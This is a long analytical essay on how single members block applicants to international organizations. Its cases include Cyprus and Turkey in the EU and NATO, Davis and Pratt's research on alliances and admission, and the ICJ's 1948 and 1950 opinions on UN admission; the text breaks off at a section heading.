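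Cyprus is one of several obstacles to Turkey's EU membership. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan said in May 2026 that purely political reasons, largely related to Cyprus, had blocked Turkey's progress, according to Kiprinform's *Christodoulides urges Turkey to meet obligations for EU accession at Montenegro summit*. But the talks have been at a standstill since 2018, and the Commission's complaints include government control of the courts and the prosecution of opposition politicians and journalists. Governments with no interest in Cyprus could easily block Turkey's accession on those grounds. Cyprus's veto also blocks the chapter in which the EU would negotiate with Turkey about the courts.

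This also weakens Cyprus's bargaining position. Lifting its veto would bring Turkey only slightly closer to joining the EU, so Turkey has little reason to concede much in return. Cyprus has more leverage over things Turkey could get soon, the most valuable of which may be a modernized customs union. Trade between Turkey and the EU reached a record of more than €210 billion in 2024.

In July 2026 Turkey's foreign minister, Hakan Fidan, said the "overwhelming majority" of the EU supported the update but that the Greek Cypriots were exercising "a certain block", according to Cyprus Mail. He complained that a member that doesn't get its way on one issue can obstruct others that matter to the rest of the EU. This is Turkey's account, but it fits what Christodoulides had said about his own strategy a month earlier. Other members may also have reasons to go slowly. The Commission lists several Turkish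 trade barriers, including product-safety paperwork that it considers contrary to the existing customs union.

### The cost to the EU and NATO

The quarrel has also damaged cooperation between the two organizations. These problems began before Cyprus joined the EU, with a Turkish grievance about European defence.

In the 1990s Turkey was an associate member of the Western European Union, a small defence organization that linked the EU to NATO. According to Blockmans (2010), in *Participation of Turkey in the EU's Common Security and Defence Policy*, Turkey could speak at meetings, propose agenda items and join military operations on the same terms as full members, but it could not block decisions. Turkey lost most of these rights when the EU took over the organization's work around 2000, because the EU's treaty did not let non-members take part in regular Council meetings.

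But the EU had few military headquarters or planners of its own and wanted to borrow NATO's. In 1999 the allies had agreed to lend them "on a case by case basis and by consensus". Turkey could therefore veto any EU operation that relied on NATO, and it tied its consent to its own role in EU defence. The two organizations reached a settlement in 2002 and 2003, known as "Berlin plus". The EU used it in 2004 to take over peacekeeping in Bosnia and Herzegovina.

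Cyprus joined the EU that same year, and each government then had a veto in an organization the other wanted to work with. Dursun-Özkanca describes both vetoes in *Double Veto Players on Transatlantic Security Relations*. Turkey blocks Cyprus from EU missions that use NATO intelligence and resources. Cyprus denies Turkey a role in EU defence that matches its military strength, and vetoes its association with the European Defence Agency, which helps members develop and buy weapons together.

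The Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *European Union Common Security and Defence Policy (CSDP) and NATO-EU Strategic Cooperation* gives Turkey's account of how the second block began. It says that a document governing Turkey's relations with the agency was nearly in force when the Greek Cypriots stopped it at a technical meeting on 14 April 2005, citing "political considerations". It adds that objections from Cyprus and other members also prevented an agreement on exchanging classified information. The ministry openly links the issues too, warning that nobody should expect progress between NATO and the EU without progress on Cyprus and on Turkey's role in EU defence.

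Most of the countries harmed by the dispute are not parties to it. Twenty-three of the EU's 27 members also belong to NATO, and they pay for forces that the two organizations cannot easily use together. When the EU sent a police mission to Afghanistan in 2007, for example, it had no agreement with NATO on protecting its officers, so it had to arrange their protection with individual countries.

A settlement on Cyprus might not end the impasse. Turkey's complaint about its lost role in European defence is older than Cyprus's EU membership, and Blockmans says Turkey also used its NATO veto to press the EU to speed up Turkey's accession. The EU's recent defence spending has added another dispute, because Turkey has no access to SAFE, an EU fund that lends money for joint arms purchases. Christodoulides maintains that Turkey "has excluded itself" by failing to reach a security agreement with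 the EU.

### Austria and the forty partners

Turkey's NATO veto against Austria did even wider damage for a time. Austria is a neutral EU member that cooperates with NATO as a partner. In 2016 its government called on the EU to halt Turkey's accession talks over human rights. Turkey responded by vetoing all NATO cooperation with Austria. As with Cyprus, Turkey retaliated in one organization over a dispute that arose in another.

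At that time the allies planned their cooperation with partner countries as a single programme, so an objection to one partner held it up for all of them. About forty countries lost out, according to The New Arab's *NATO ends partnership deadlock over Turkey-Austria dispute*. Austria's defence minister, Hans Peter Doskozil, accused Turkey of endangering Europe's security interests.

In May 2017 the 28 allies agreed to plan cooperation with each partner individually, which let Turkey keep blocking Austria without blocking anyone else. Officials expected Turkey to do so, and said they hoped the two countries would resolve their bilateral issues quickly.

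Separating the decisions was a simple and sensible fix. The allies didn't have to judge who was right, and Turkey gave up nothing it wanted, since it had no quarrel with the other partners. But the change probably did little for Austria. While the dispute was hurting dozens of countries, many governments had a reason to press Turkey to relent. After the change, Turkey could hold out alone more easily, and fewer governments shared Austria's complaint. Turkey also kept its veto, which it later used to delay the entry of Finland and Sweden.

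### Why no formula has settled it

Georgia and Russia's territorial dispute was almost as bitter, but neither denied that the other was a state, and they could define their trade corridors by map coordinates without saying whose land lay between the terminals. A decision to admit Cyprus, however, has to name the applicant and give its government a seat. Turkey would see the name "the Republic of Cyprus" as conceding the point in dispute, and the Republic would reject any description of it as the government of only half the island.

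The two sides have come closest to status-neutral wording in documents that record both positions. When Turkey signed the Additional Protocol in July 2005, it declared that its signature did not amount to recognising the Republic of Cyprus. The EU's members rejected this in a declaration that September, insisting that recognition of every member was a necessary part of accession. The signature stood, but Turkey then refused to open its ports to Cypriot ships. Likewise, the OECD prints a note from the EU's members beside Turkey's so that it can publish figures on Cyprus without choosing between them. Nobody has found a similar arrangement for a seat on the Council.

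An equivalent might still be possible. Turkey already sits with Cyprus in the UN and the Council of Europe without recognising it, so shared membership need not imply recognition. Voting to admit Cyprus would be more awkward, but the OECD's convention lets the Council excuse a member from voting if all the others agree. At the WTO, Turkey let Armenia join but declined to have treaty relations with it. A similar arrangement might spare Turkey embarrassment over Cyprus, if that were the main problem.

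Turkey probably also values the leverage, and may fear how Cyprus would use a vote in NATO. The EU admitted Cyprus over Turkey's protests, which gave Cyprus a veto over Turkey's interests there, and NATO membership would give Cyprus a second veto. This is an inference from Turkey's experience with the EU, since Turkish officials talk instead about the balance on the island.

The two vetoes make a trade possible because each government controls something the other wants. In December 2025, Christodoulides proposed that Turkey let Cyprus into Partnership for Peace in exchange for Cyprus gradually lifting its obstacles to closer ties between Turkey and the EU, according to Cyprus Mail's *Christodoulides proposes tradeoff with Turkey* (2025). He had discussed the idea with NATO's secretary general and Germany's chancellor.

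But the offer also required the two sides to resume settlement talks "within the agreed framework", which means a federation, while Turkey was asking for two states. This tied the trade to the settlement dispute, which it might have avoided. A version limited to Partnership for Peace and the customs union would have a better chance, though Cyprus would then be using its leverage for something other than reunification. So far, neither government has found a bargain that would gain it more than it would lose at home by conceding.

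Georgia also had Western friends who wanted a deal, and both it and Russia accepted Switzerland as mediator. Turkey and Cyprus are both established members of the organizations where they block, and their vetoes have no expiry date. The EU could offer Turkey more than Switzerland could offer Russia, but Turkey doesn't accept it as neutral. The Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs argued in *Regarding the European Commission's 2025 Report on Türkiye* (2025) that the EU takes sides on Cyprus and so cannot help to settle the dispute. Cyprus's success in making its demands common EU policy has therefore made the EU less acceptable to Turkey as a mediator.

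The positions were much the same at the end of 2026. On 4 November the Commission again called on Turkey to normalise its relations with Cyprus, in a report that mentioned the island 52 times (Cyprus Mail, *EU tells Turkey to ‘normalise relations’ with Republic of Cyprus*, 2026). Turkey rejected the report as prejudiced and unfair the same day (Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Regarding the European Commission’s 2026 Report on Türkiye*, 2026). Later that month Christodoulides said Turkey wanted progress with the EU but still opposed linking that progress to Cyprus (Cyprus Mail, *Turkey’s EU progress linked to Cyprus issue, president says*, 2026).

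## How often politics decides admission, and how blocks end

The disputes over Russia, North Macedonia and Cyprus left a long public record because they were bitter and slow, so they are a poor guide to how common such blocks are. Nobody seems to have counted the applicants that a single member has held up over an unrelated dispute. Researchers have recorded which states end up in which organizations and how often EU members use a veto, but neither count measures how often these blocks occur.

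### Who gets in

Much of the evidence on membership comes from Christina Davis, a political scientist at Harvard, who coded the accession rules of 322 organizations for her book *Discriminatory Clubs* (2023). Most charters leave the conditions for membership vague and let the members vote, often by unanimity or a supermajority, as Davis explains in *Who Joins the Club?* (2025). Few set clear conditions and provide for a check that applicants meet them, although we would expect both if organizations existed only to solve shared problems. She argues that founders keep the conditions vague on purpose so that they can choose whom to admit. Where accession rules are strict, Kaoutzanis, Poast and Urpelainen (2016) suggest a more benign motive in *Not letting ‘bad apples’ spoil the bunch*: newly democratic founders want to keep out states that would undermine the organization.

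Davis and Pratt (2020), in *The forces of attraction*, tested whether members use this freedom to favour their friends. They studied 231 organizations with an economic task, such as trade bodies, development banks and commodity groups, from 1949 to 2014. Friendship should hardly matter for admission to a cotton committee, unlike a military alliance. About a third of the organizations (75) had what the study calls stringent accession, meaning that an applicant needs a supermajority, unanimity or the approval of a particular committee.

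Each observation in the study pairs one state with one organization in one year. Davis and Pratt left out organizations that any state can join, and pairings of regional bodies with states outside the region, because members have no real choice to make in these cases. That left 570,695 observations, and the state was a member in 36.9% of them.

Their main measure of political alignment is the share of an organization's members with which the state has a formal alliance. This share averages 15% and is zero in half of the observations. A second measure records whether the state is allied with the member that has the largest economy. As a check, they used the similarity of states' full sets of alliances and of their UN votes. The models control for trade with the members, income, economic size, democracy, distance, colonial history and past military clashes.

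Alignment made a clear difference on all of these measures:

- Raising the share of allied members from 15% to 42% (one standard deviation) raised the probability of membership by about six percentage points.
- An alliance with the largest economy raised it by twelve points.
- When the same state's alliances changed over time, a shift of one standard deviation went with a rise of about nine points.

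Davis and Pratt also studied 68 states that gained or lost at least ten alliances in a single year, as Turkey did when it joined NATO in 1952. Over the next five years, these states were more likely to join organizations with many of their new allies and less likely to join ones with many of their former allies. Alliances had no clear effect on whether a state left an organization.

The study's best-known figure, 44%, comes from a finite mixture model. The model assumes that each observation could have come from either of two processes, one driven by alliances and one by trade, and estimates the weight of each. Alliances got 44.1% of the weight and trade got 55.9%. Measuring ties with the largest economy instead of with the average member raised the alliance share to 56%. The alliance share was about 30% for democracies and 51% for other states.

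The 44% figure is better read as evidence that alliances explain the pattern of membership almost as well as trade does, which is striking for economic organizations. It is not the share of applications that politics decided. Very few observations belonged entirely to one process, and in most of these state-years no government was deciding on an application, because the state was already a member or had never asked to be one.

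Friendly countries also get easier terms. The United States encouraged GATT members to admit Japan without making it remove substantial trade barriers. China, by contrast, was close to approval when the Tiananmen massacre of 1989 led GATT members to suspend the talks. Davis found the same favouritism in regional organizations. Her analysis of 197 of them suggests that alliances matter as much as geography for membership, according to Development and Cooperation's *What geopolitics have to do with golf clubs*.

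### What the critics doubt

The most serious gap in this evidence is that it rarely shows who applied. In a review of Christina L. Davis's *Discriminatory Clubs* (2023), Stone (2023) points out that for most organizations we can see when a country joined but not whether it had applied. Allies might belong to the same organizations because members reject other applicants, or because states apply only where their allies are members. The trade regime is the exception because its records include application dates, and they show that alliances predicted both who applied and who was admitted. But Stone notes that these two results may not be separate, since a country at odds with the United States may not apply because it expects a refusal.

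Stone also asks whether an applicant's friendship with the leading member matters more than its friendship with the average member. Models using either measure perform about as well, but in the book's accounts of organizations that include the United States, Washington's decision nearly always determines the outcome. If only the leading state mattered, Georgia should have had little influence over Russia's entry. Stone contrasts this view with Schneider's finding that formal rules let weak countries extract concessions. The two ideas seem compatible, since a powerful friend can advance an application and soften the terms, while a weak member with a veto can still block it.

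The link between alliances and membership may also reflect shared ideology or culture rather than security, since voting at the UN predicts membership well too.

Carnegie (2024), in *The Role of Rivals in International Organizations*, asks why members would want to keep rivals out, since rivals inside an organization might trade and talk more, become less hostile and be restrained by its rules. Alignment could then be a result of membership rather than a cause of it. The evidence from sudden breaks in alliances partly addresses this concern, because there the alliances changed first. Carnegie also suggests that the pattern may hold mainly for Western organizations, citing research on the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in which China appears to use membership to court countries with which its ties are weak. Members also have options besides full admission and rejection, such as admitting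 a rival but restricting its access to sensitive information.

Davis and Pratt acknowledge that causation is hard to establish from observational data. Still, the association holds across many measures and samples, so political friendship probably helps a state gain admission.

### Why friendship does not predict a lone veto

Favouring friends differs from blocking an applicant to win an unrelated dispute with it. Favouritism is a tendency across many members and years, whereas a single member, even one on good terms with the applicant in most other ways, can impose such a block.

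Bulgaria's block in 2020 shows that a single member can stop an applicant with close ties to most of the others. North Macedonia had joined NATO that March, so it had a formal alliance with 21 of the EU's 27 members, including Bulgaria. On Davis and Pratt's main measure, it was an extremely well-connected applicant. If Bulgaria had not been an ally, the allied share would have fallen from 21 to 20 out of 27, and by the study's estimate the probability of membership would have dropped by less than one percentage point. Yet Bulgaria's objection alone was enough to stop the talks, an effect that an average over all members cannot capture.

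The study also found that alliances mattered less in organizations with strict accession rules. This may be because strict rules keep politics out, or because an applicant's allies cannot get it admitted over one member's objection where every member must agree. The data do not separate these explanations, so the result does not support an argument for or against unanimity.

### The count of EU vetoes

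The best running count of vetoes is for the EU. The Centre for European Reform's *Does EU enlargement require voting reform?* reports 45 between 2011 and 2025, a third of them in the last year and a half. Hungary cast 19 and Poland seven. *Is the EU's own veto right a leverage tool?* (Heinz 2026) cites a newer tally by Michal Ovádek of University College London, which had reached 48 by March 2026, with 21 from Hungary.

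Both counts include vetoes on matters other than admission. According to Euronews, Ovádek's covers foreign policy, budget decisions and steps in enlargement. The Centre for European Reform's includes vetoes of non-binding statements by EU leaders and gives no breakdown by subject, but most of its examples have nothing to do with admission. In 2020, for instance, Cyprus used its veto on sanctions against Belarus, which was not seeking membership, as leverage over the EU in its unrelated dispute with Turkey.

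A veto on enlargement may not delay an applicant. In December 2025 Hungary blocked the member states' annual conclusions on enlargement. Denmark, then chairing the meetings, issued the same draft in its own name with the support of all 26 member states other than Hungary, according to European Western Balkans' *Hungary vetoes Council conclusions, Denmark issues Presidency conclusions* (2025).

A count also gives every veto equal weight, even though Greece held up North Macedonia for years and a veto on a summit statement may matter for a week. Bruegel's approach is more useful here because it names four would-be members as particular victims of vetoes.

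The 45 vetoes are hard to sort into fair and unfair. The Centre for European Reform says some reflected genuine disagreements about policy, while others came from bilateral quarrels or attempts to extract concessions. But governments present every veto as a defence of sovereignty, and the EU has no formal test for telling the two kinds apart, as Euronews noted in a later article.

### Eleven more blocks

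Without a proper count, individual cases are the best evidence on how blocks end. The cases in the table come from several kinds of organization, and not all clearly involve an unrelated dispute. The accounts of Turkey's blocks mostly follow Ovalı's *Türkiye-NATO İlişkilerinde Veto Krizleri*, which compares six NATO disputes between 2009 and 2022. Bacigalupo and Kyris describe the two cases that involve Croatia. Three rows concern cooperation with NATO short of membership, or a return to its military command, and are included because a single member could likewise block them by withholding consent.

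| Objector | Applicant | Body | Demand | Duration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | United Kingdom | European Economic Community | No specific concession; France disliked Britain's closeness to the United States | 1963–1969 | France relented under a new president; Britain joined in 1973 |
| Turkey | Greece | NATO (return to its military command) | A new division of command in the Aegean | 1976–1980 | Turkey's new military ruler gave way after American persuasion |
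| United States | Iran | WTO | Changes in its nuclear policy and its support for terrorism | 1996–2005 for the first step alone | Members agreed to examine the application in 2005; Iran is still outside |
| Paraguay | Venezuela | Mercosur, a South American trade bloc | No specific concession; Paraguayan senators objected to Venezuela's government | 2006–2012 | The other members suspended Paraguay and admitted Venezuela |
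| Slovenia | Croatia | EU | A sea border in Piran Bay | Under a year, ending in 2009 | The two agreed to arbitration; Croatia joined in 2013 |
| Turkey | Israel | NATO (partnership) | Redress for a deadly raid on an aid ship in 2010 | 2010–2016 | Turkey eased the block in 2012 and ended it in 2016, the year the two settled |
| Turkey | Egypt | NATO (partnership) | No specific concession; relations broke down after Egypt's 2013 coup | 2013–2021 | Turkey lifted the block as relations recovered |
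| Italy | India | Missile Technology Control Regime | The return of two detained marines, according to press reports | October 2015 to June 2016 | Both marines were home by June 2016, when India joined |
| Croatia | Serbia | EU | Better treatment of Serbia's Croat minority, among other things | April to July 2016 | Croatia let the talks continue; Serbia is still outside |
| Turkey | Finland | NATO | Action against Kurdish groups, extraditions and an end to an arms embargo | May 2022 to April 2023 | Finland signed pledges and joined |
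| Turkey | Sweden | NATO | The same | May 2022 to January 2024 | Sweden signed pledges and passed a new terrorism law; it joined in March 2024 |

### Which demands get paid

Five of these blocks ended within two years: those against Croatia, India, Serbia, Finland and Sweden. In each, the objector wanted something specific that the applicant could deliver, or at least begin to deliver, without giving up much. Croatia's talks restarted once Slovenia got a procedure for deciding where the border lay, though it did not yet have the border it wanted.

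The blocks against Britain, Venezuela and Egypt lasted at least six years. The objector disliked the applicant's government or its choice of allies, and no obvious concession would have satisfied it. Britain could hardly give up its close ties to the United States, and Egypt's new rulers were not going to undo their own coup. None of the applicants made a concession, and the blocks ended because France changed presidents, Paraguay's partners suspended it and Turkey changed its policy.

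This fits the bargaining model, in which an applicant concedes only if it values membership more than what it gives up. The fit is imperfect, since Greece's demand that its neighbour change its name was definite, yet the neighbour took ten years to agree. Objectors with small grievances may also give up sooner, in which case the short blocks reflect the objector's patience more than the kind of demand.

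Turkey used its veto at NATO twice over the YPG, a Kurdish militia in Syria, which allows a closer comparison. It regards the YPG as part of the PKK, an armed Kurdish group that it has fought for decades. In late 2019 it blocked a defence plan for Poland and the Baltic states and demanded that the alliance classify the YPG as terrorist. The United States was working with the militia against Islamic State, and the allies refused. Turkey dropped the veto in July 2020 without getting what it wanted. Of the six disputes that Ovalı compares, the veto achieved least in this one.

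In 2022 Turkey raised its complaints about the YPG with Finland and Sweden, which were applying to join NATO. On 28 June they signed a memorandum promising not to support the YPG, which the text called an "organization" without the word "terrorist". Namık Tan, a retired Turkish ambassador, said the wording let every party claim victory. Turkey got more from the two applicants than it had from its allies, partly because it asked for less and partly because the applicants needed its consent more. The memorandum was not legally binding, which helps to explain why Turkey held on to its last veto point, ratification, for many more months.

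Third parties often provide some of the concessions that end a block. Days after Finland and Sweden signed, President Biden said he supported selling F-16 fighter jets to Turkey, and Ovalı considers the bargaining over those jets one of the main reasons Turkey finally ratified Sweden's accession. Something similar may have happened with Turkey's block on Israel's cooperation with NATO. The alliance approved Turkey's request for Patriot air-defence missiles on 4 December 2012, and Turkey partly lifted the block later that month. Neither side confirmed a trade, but Turkish newspapers linked the two decisions.

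Other members can also make a block harder to sustain. While Turkey was keeping Israel out of NATO activities in 2012, some allies reportedly responded by blocking joint programmes with Egypt, Tunisia, Jordan and countries in the Caucasus and the Balkans. This hurt partners that had done nothing wrong, and it is unclear whether it influenced Turkey. Mercosur's members went furthest by suspending Paraguay, which had been vetoing Venezuela's entry. Their official reason was the Paraguayan parliament's removal of the president in a hurried impeachment, not the veto. Venezuela entered within weeks. Few organizations could do the same, since most have no rule for suspending a member just for blocking an admission.

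It is often hard to tell whether a veto produced the result that followed it. Ovalı judges that Turkey's blocks were partly effective in every case but the defence plan, yet concedes that nobody can measure how much they contributed to the later improvement in relations with Egypt and Austria. Ovalı infers that the block on Austria is over because relations improved after Chancellor Sebastian Kurz resigned in 2021, but there has been no clear public statement confirming this.

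### Why the cases cannot give a rate

The share of applicants in the table that made concessions is a poor measure of how often vetoes succeed. Turkey accounts for five of the eleven rows, partly because Ovalı was looking for Turkish vetoes. A similar study of another country's diplomacy would probably find cases that are missing here. NATO's deliberations are secret, so even the dates of Turkey's blocks are estimates from press reports, and Ovalı says nobody can know whether there were others.

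Many blocks never become public. In an interview with Genieser in *Members Only*, Davis recalls a Korean official saying that when South Korea wanted to join the OECD in the 1980s, it was politely told that the organization was an exclusive club and did not take everyone who wished to join. Nobody gave a clear reason. South Korea joined in 1996, after it had become a democracy and the Cold War had ended. No list of vetoes would include its earlier attempt, because there was no formal application to veto. UN membership is unusual because the Security Council records its vetoes.

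The missing cases probably skew the table in both directions. An applicant that quietly settles a small quarrel before applying leaves no record, so demands that are easy to meet may succeed more often than the table shows. Impossible demands may also be more common than it shows, because a country that expects one may never apply, as with Cyprus and NATO. The cases that newspapers report tend to fall in between, where the demand is large enough to cause a public fight but the applicant still thinks it has a chance.

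## Limiting the reasons for refusing an applicant

An incumbent that blocks an applicant to gain fishing waters has a reason unrelated to membership. An obvious remedy is a closed list of admission conditions that no member may lawfully add to, which is meant to rule out such reasons. The UN has had such a list since the International Court of Justice interpreted the UN Charter in 1948, and its members have had many chances to test it.

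### The deadlock of 1947

In 1947 the Security Council had eleven members, and recommending an applicant required seven votes and no veto from a permanent member. Five of the applicants had fought on Germany's side in the Second World War: Bulgaria, Finland, Hungary, Italy and Romania. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, argued that the Potsdam Agreement of 1945 and the peace treaties meant that all five should enter together (Gordon, 1949, *International Law-International Court of Justice-Advisory Opinions-Admission to Membership in the United Nations*). The United States and Britain replied that Potsdam allowed but did not require the wartime allies to support these applications, and left them free to judge each one on its merits.

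On 1 October 1947 the UN Security Council decided, by nine votes to two, to vote on each application separately. Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania, which the Soviet Union backed, each received fewer than seven votes. The Soviet Union then vetoed the applications of Italy and Finland, as N.Z.P.A.—Reuter's *Russia Uses Her 22nd. Veto In The United Nations* reported, although it accepted that both countries met the conditions for membership.

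The Western members also kept applicants out, but they gave reasons that fitted the Charter. In the debate on Bulgaria, recorded in the UN Security Council's *Security Council Official Records* (1947), the American delegate, Warren Austin, argued that Bulgaria was not peace-loving because it supported guerrillas fighting the Greek government. He added that it was breaking the human rights clauses of its peace treaty, which cast doubt on its willingness to carry out the Charter's obligations. Poland's delegate answered that nobody had supported the accusations with facts.

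The following month the General Assembly asked the Court for an advisory opinion, which carries legal authority but is not binding. It asked whether a member may make its consent to an applicant's admission depend on conditions that Article 4 of the Charter does not mention. In particular, it asked whether a member that agrees an applicant meets the Article 4 conditions may still insist that other states be admitted with it.

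### What the Court decided

In *Conditions of Admission of a State to Membership in the United Nations* (1948), the International Court of Justice answered no to both parts of the question before it, by nine votes to six. The judges counted five conditions in Article 4 and held that they were sufficient: an applicant must be a state, be peace-loving, accept the Charter's obligations, be able to carry them out, and be willing to do so.

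The majority relied mainly on the text. Article 4 opens membership to all states that meet the conditions it lists, and the list would lose its significance if members could demand other things. The article's next paragraph deals with the admission of "any such State", meaning one that meets those conditions. If the list were only a minimum, members would have an almost unlimited power to add conditions, and the judges thought the drafters would have used different wording if they had wanted that. The Security Council's rules of procedure also required it to decide whether an applicant was peace-loving and was able and willing to carry out the Charter's obligations, and "accordingly" whether to recommend it. Because the majority found the text clear, it did not consult the drafting records.

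The Court also rejected the argument that the Council and the Assembly, as political bodies, could consider any factor they liked, because a political body must still obey the treaty that sets its powers.

Whether members could make one admission depend on another was an easier question. The Court called this a new condition, unrelated to the five, because it concerned states other than the applicant. An applicant can reform its own courts or army, but Italy could not control whether Bulgaria qualified. Members therefore had to examine each application separately and on its own merits.

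### The case for political discretion

Four of the dissenting judges wrote a joint opinion, *Dissenting Opinion of Judges Basdevant, Winiarski, Sir Arnold McNair and Read* (Basdevant, Winiarski and colleagues, 1948), which is still a good statement of why incumbents might want to keep their discretion. They pointed out that many treaties let a state join by its own declaration, but the drafters of the Charter had two political bodies decide. That would be odd if those bodies only had to check five conditions. Members of a political body may normally consider anything relevant, so any limit on that freedom has to be clear, and Article 4 does not say that an applicant that meets the conditions must be admitted. On this reading, the conditions are necessary but not sufficient.

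The drafting records gave the dissenters some support. A committee at the 1945 San Francisco conference had declined to list the factors members should examine. It reported that this did not mean that "considerations of all kinds cannot be brought into account". In the French version, the committee referred to judging whether an admission was expedient, which goes further than checking whether the applicant qualifies.

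The four judges denied that a member adds a condition to the Charter when it objects to an applicant on political grounds. Every member must refuse an applicant that fails one of the five conditions, they reasoned, but members can ignore another member's political objection. That argument is fair for a member with one vote among many, but much weaker for a permanent member of the Security Council, because the others cannot ignore its veto.

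The joint dissenters accepted that members must act in good faith and in line with the UN's purposes. But they left politicians to judge the merits of any particular political consideration, so in their view a member could lawfully tie one admission to another. The Soviet judge, Krylov, went further in *Dissenting Opinion by M. Krylov (translation)*, arguing that the political bodies should interpret the Charter themselves.

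The majority's reading is better because the article says membership "is open" to states that qualify. The dissenters' argument would be stronger in a military alliance, where no list of conditions could cover every reason for not wanting to defend a newcomer.

### Silence and elastic conditions

The ruling left members two ways to keep blocking applicants over unrelated disputes. One was to give no reason for their vote. The Court reasoned that a member's private reasons are "subject to no control", so the Assembly's question could only concern what members said about their votes. Members still had to follow Article 4 when they voted, so a silent veto over a dispute about fishing waters would break the Charter, but nobody could prove it. Gordon therefore concluded that the ruling had limited practical effect, and cited another dissenter, Judge Zoričić, who had pointed out that a member may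 keep its reasons to itself.

The judges in the joint dissent found this distinction strange, since a member could base its vote on a consideration it was forbidden to mention in the debate. A rule that covers only stated reasons also penalizes candour, as the 2011 ruling on Greece's bilateral promise did.

The other way was to describe the dispute in the Charter's terms. The Court allowed members to consider any factor they could "reasonably and in good faith" connect with the five conditions, and it called those conditions very wide and very elastic. An incumbent that wants fishing waters could say that an applicant is not peace-loving because it refuses to settle its sea border. Austin's speech on Bulgaria shows how broad the conditions are, since it covered border incidents, elections, arrests and the execution of an opposition leader.

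Members soon disagreed about which reasons for refusal were still allowed. According to a United Nations record, one delegate argued in an Assembly committee that the Court had ruled out objections to an applicant's form of government or its lack of diplomatic relations with another state. The United States could have replied that repression in Bulgaria broke a treaty and so was relevant to whether Bulgaria would keep its promises. Both arguments are reasonable, and no one was responsible for deciding between them.

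At first the Soviet side used neither way around the ruling. When the Assembly debated whether to recommend that members follow the opinion, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Vyshinsky, declared that no such opinion existed. Six judges had dissented, and two of the nine in the majority had added separate opinions that he read as allowing political considerations, so he counted eight of the fifteen on his side. His count was doubtful, because both of those judges had voted for the Court's answer. Another United Nations record shows that, after the ruling, the delegate of Soviet Ukraine told the Security Council that the "Anglo-American bloc's" stand on five applicants made it impossible for him to vote for eight others, and he named all thirteen. The ruling had made this kind of linkage unlawful, but members that practised it openly faced no penalty.

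### The Assembly cannot act alone

The Assembly then asked the Court, in November 1949, whether it could admit a state by its own decision when the Council had made no recommendation, either for lack of votes or because of a veto.

The International Court of Justice's *Competence of the General Assembly for the Admission of a State* (1950) held, by twelve votes to two, that the Assembly cannot admit a state without a Security Council recommendation. The Court based this on Article 4, which provides for the Assembly's decision "upon the recommendation of the Security Council". It also held that the Assembly had no power to treat a Council vote as a recommendation when the Council considered that it had made none. The two dissenters, Judges Alvarez and Azevedo, had both been in the 1948 majority.

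The Assembly asked its question on the assumption that a veto left the Council without a recommendation, so the Court did not decide whether a veto counts when the member casting it gives an unlawful reason. If such a veto didn't count, the 1948 ruling would have real force. As things stand, a member can break the ruling's limits on reasons and still block the applicant.

### The package of 1955

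The deadlock ended with the kind of bargain that the Court had ruled out. By late 1955 there were 18 applicants besides South Korea and South Vietnam, whose divided countries posed a separate problem. Twenty-eight states sponsored a resolution asking the Council to consider all 18, according to the 1955 United Nations yearbook. Canada's delegate called admission a primarily political problem that only a compromise could solve. Australia's delegate supported the resolution but regretted that it sacrificed Article 4. Cuba proposed amendments mentioning the Charter's conditions and the 1948 opinion, but only seven members voted for them. The resolution passed by 52 votes to two, with Cuba and China, whose seat the government in Taiwan still held, voting against.

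On 13 December the Council voted on each applicant separately, which France said was enough to comply with Article 4, but everyone knew that the votes were linked. China vetoed Mongolia, which it did not regard as an independent state. The Soviet Union vetoed 13 of the other applicants on the list, as well as South Korea and South Vietnam, which China had tried to add.

The next day the Soviet delegate withdrew most of these objections and proposed admitting 16 of the original 18 applicants, leaving out Mongolia and Japan. The United States tried to add Japan back, but the Soviet Union vetoed this. The Council approved the 16, and the Assembly admitted them the same evening. The Soviet delegate later explained that only China's veto of Mongolia had prevented all 18 from being admitted, so there was no reason to reconsider Japan alone.

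Japan joined the United Nations in December 1956, two months after signing a declaration with the Soviet Union that ended the state of war between them and promised Soviet support for its application. Mongolia was not admitted until 1961.

The package broke the 1948 ruling in substance, if not in form, but most members thought, probably rightly, that the result was worth it. Each bloc accepted applicants it disliked in exchange for those it wanted, and the 16 newcomers did not have to concede anything to either bloc. The deal was much closer to the mutually beneficial issue linkage that economists describe than to Bulgaria's demand on North Macedonia. A ban on all linkage would also stop such trades and could leave applicants waiting longer.

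### Later vetoes

After 1955 vetoes of applicants became rarer, and members usually explained them in terms closer to Article 4. The table gives four examples.

| Applicant | Veto | The objector's stated reason | The supporters' answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh, 1972 | China | It had not complied with UN resolutions on troop withdrawal and prisoners after the 1971 war | It met the Charter's conditions | Entered in 1974 |
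| North and South Vietnam, 1975 | United States | The Council had refused to consider South Korea's application | Each application should stand on its own merits | Both stayed out |
| Vietnam, by then united, 1976 | United States | Its failure to account for missing American servicemen cast doubt on its willingness to meet Charter obligations | This was a bilateral matter | Entered in 1977 |
| Palestine, 2024 | United States | Statehood should come from direct negotiations with Israel, and it was unclear whether the applicant met the criteria for a state | It met the conditions, and membership would support a two-state settlement | The Assembly asked the Council to reconsider |

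The United States vetoed Vietnam's admission twice. In 1975 it openly made one admission depend on another, as the Soviet Union had in 1947. A year later its reason was the issue of missing American servicemen, which it could connect with the Charter's conditions. The 1948 ruling may have encouraged the change, although the servicemen were also a powerful issue in American politics. The second veto blocked Vietnam's admission just as the first had. All fourteen other Council members voted for Vietnam in 1976, which suggests that no member without a stake in the dispute saw the servicemen as a bar to membership. The United States dropped its opposition after Jimmy Carter became president.

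China's reason for vetoing Bangladesh is harder to dismiss, because ignoring UN resolutions bears on a state's willingness to carry out its obligations. But China was an ally of Pakistan, from which Bangladesh had just broken away, and Pakistan wanted its prisoners back. China stopped blocking Bangladesh after Pakistan had recognized the new state and the governments involved had settled the prisoners' return. Since that settlement also dealt with China's stated objection, the timing fits both a genuine concern about the resolutions and a favour to an ally.

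Part of the American explanation for vetoing Palestine's admission falls within the Charter, because an applicant must be a state and governments disagree about whether Palestine is one. But the United States also demands that statehood come from negotiations with Israel. Article 4 contains no such requirement, and imposing it would let Israel, which is not on the Security Council, hold up the admission. The Council's vote in April 2024 was twelve to one, with two abstentions. In May the General Assembly declared, by 143 votes to nine, that Palestine qualified for membership. Under the 1950 opinion, the Assembly could not admit Palestine without the Council's recommendation.

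### Giving a list force

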